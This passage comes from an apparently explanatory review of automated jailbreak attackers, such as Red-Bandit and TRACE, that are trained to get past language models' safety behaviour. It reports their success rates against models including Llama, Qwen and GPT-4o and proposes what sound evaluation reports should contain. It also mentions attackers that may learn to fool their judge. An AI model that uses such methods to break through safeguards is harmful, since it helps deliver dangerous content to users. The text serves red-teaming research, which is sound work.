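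One of their main tests instead searched each reply for typical refusal phrases and counted the attack as successful if it found none, so the car reply would probably count as a success. On this test, their attackers succeeded within ten attempts on 96% to 99% of requests to Llama-2-7B. On HarmBench, where a trained classifier judged the replies, the rate was 66% to 69% for the same victim and number of attempts. The requests and training data also differed, so the judge may account for only part of the gap.

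### Can an attacker learn without the victim?

*Red-Bandit* also raises the more basic question of whether the attacker's skill comes from the victim's feedback at all. Its ten attackers are versions of Mistral-7B, each trained to write in one style, such as slang or role play. They never query a victim during training. Their reward depends only on whether the safety classifier Llama Guard classifies the attack text as unsafe. During the attack, a bandit algorithm uses the victim's replies to choose among the styles.

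In a separate experiment, Ziakas and colleagues compared this reward with one based on the victim's reply and with an equal mix of the two. The attacker was built on Llama 3.1 8B. It first learned to imitate 80,000 existing attack prompts and then trained with a variant of GRPO. The table shows how many of 200 HarmBench requests succeeded at least once in 20 attempts.

| What earned the reward | Success on Llama 3.1 8B | Success on Qwen3-8B | Training time |
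|---|---|---|---|
| Attack text | 56.0% | 82.0% | 24 hours |
| Victim's reply | 46.0% | 76.0% | 42 hours |
| Both | 58.5% | 77.5% | 40 hours |

Rewarding the text alone worked at least as well as rewarding the victim's reply and took little more than half the time. With 200 requests, the six-point difference on Qwen could easily be chance and the ten-point difference on Llama is borderline, but neither is evidence that the victim's feedback helped.

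This is surprising, because an attacker could earn the text reward by stating the harmful request openly. Most of the useful skill may have come from the imitation stage, which the three attackers shared. The table has no score for the attacker after that stage alone, so it doesn't show how much any of the rewards added. The reply reward may also have left many groups without a success to learn from. Ziakas and colleagues do not name the victim whose replies earned the reward. If it was a third model, the 46% and 76% are results on held-out victims. Some test requests also appeared in the training data, which may have raised all the scores.

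A smaller experiment measures the effects of training and of feedback during the attack separately. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the untrained attacker succeeded on 38.5% of single attempts when it chose styles at random. Letting the bandit choose styles based on the victim's replies raised this to 50.9%, while training on attack text alone raised it to 55.8%. With both, the attacker succeeded on 58.7%. For an attacker that was already trained, the victim's feedback added 2.9 points, or about three of the 104 test requests.

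Despite these results, the victim's feedback may be useful in some cases. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, an attacker's success against GPT-5.6-Luna depended heavily on which model it had trained against first. General practice at writing attacks may be enough against small open models but not against a hardened one. To find out how much an attacker learned from a victim, researchers would need to compare it with both an untrained attacker and one trained without querying a victim.

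### What a sound report should contain

A success rate is hard to interpret without information that rules out other explanations for it. The table lists the main requirements and applies them to He and colleagues' study of TRACE, one of the more thorough in this field.

| What to report | What it helps to establish | What He and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the untrained attacker | How much training added | 29.0% on average, under the training judge |
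| Success on held-out victims | Whether the attacker learned one model's quirks | Results on other open models and on commercial ones |
| Verdicts from a held-out judge | Whether the attacker learned to fool its judge | Two other judges for the main comparison |
| Number of queries, in training and in testing | How much searching each success required | Up to five turns per attempt in testing; 3.16 victim calls per conversation in training |
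| Replay and attacker reuse, separately | Whether the attack text or the attacker's skill transfers | Transfer results for attacker reuse |

These requirements work best together. The mixed TRACE attacker never trained on Qwen, but it scored 89.6% there under its training judge, 87.2% under LlamaGuard4 and 87.0% under GPT-4o. This is strong evidence of real success, because the victim and two of the judges were new. But the untrained attacker already succeeded against Qwen 43.0% of the time, according to the training judge alone. Measuring the gain under GPT-4o would require scoring the untrained attacker with GPT-4o too.

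The same attacker reached 96.7% on GPT-4o and 93.1% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, again with LlamaGuard4 as the judge. It had five attempts per request. If the judge mistook 5% of failed attempts for successes, independently each time, it would report at least one success on 23% of requests even if every attack failed. The 29.0% baseline was measured only on the three open models, so it doesn't show how much of the success on commercial models came from training.

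Query counts matter most when researchers compare a trained attacker with a search method. A comparison by He and colleagues gave the single-message methods roughly as many victim calls per test request as the other methods. But TRACE had also queried its training victims throughout training, and these extra queries are worthwhile only if the attacker is used on enough new requests.

Finally, He and colleagues' transfer results cover only reusing the attacker against other models. They do not show whether a conversation that succeeds against one model would also work if copied to another. In Feng and colleagues' study, copying conversations worked less often than reusing the attacker.
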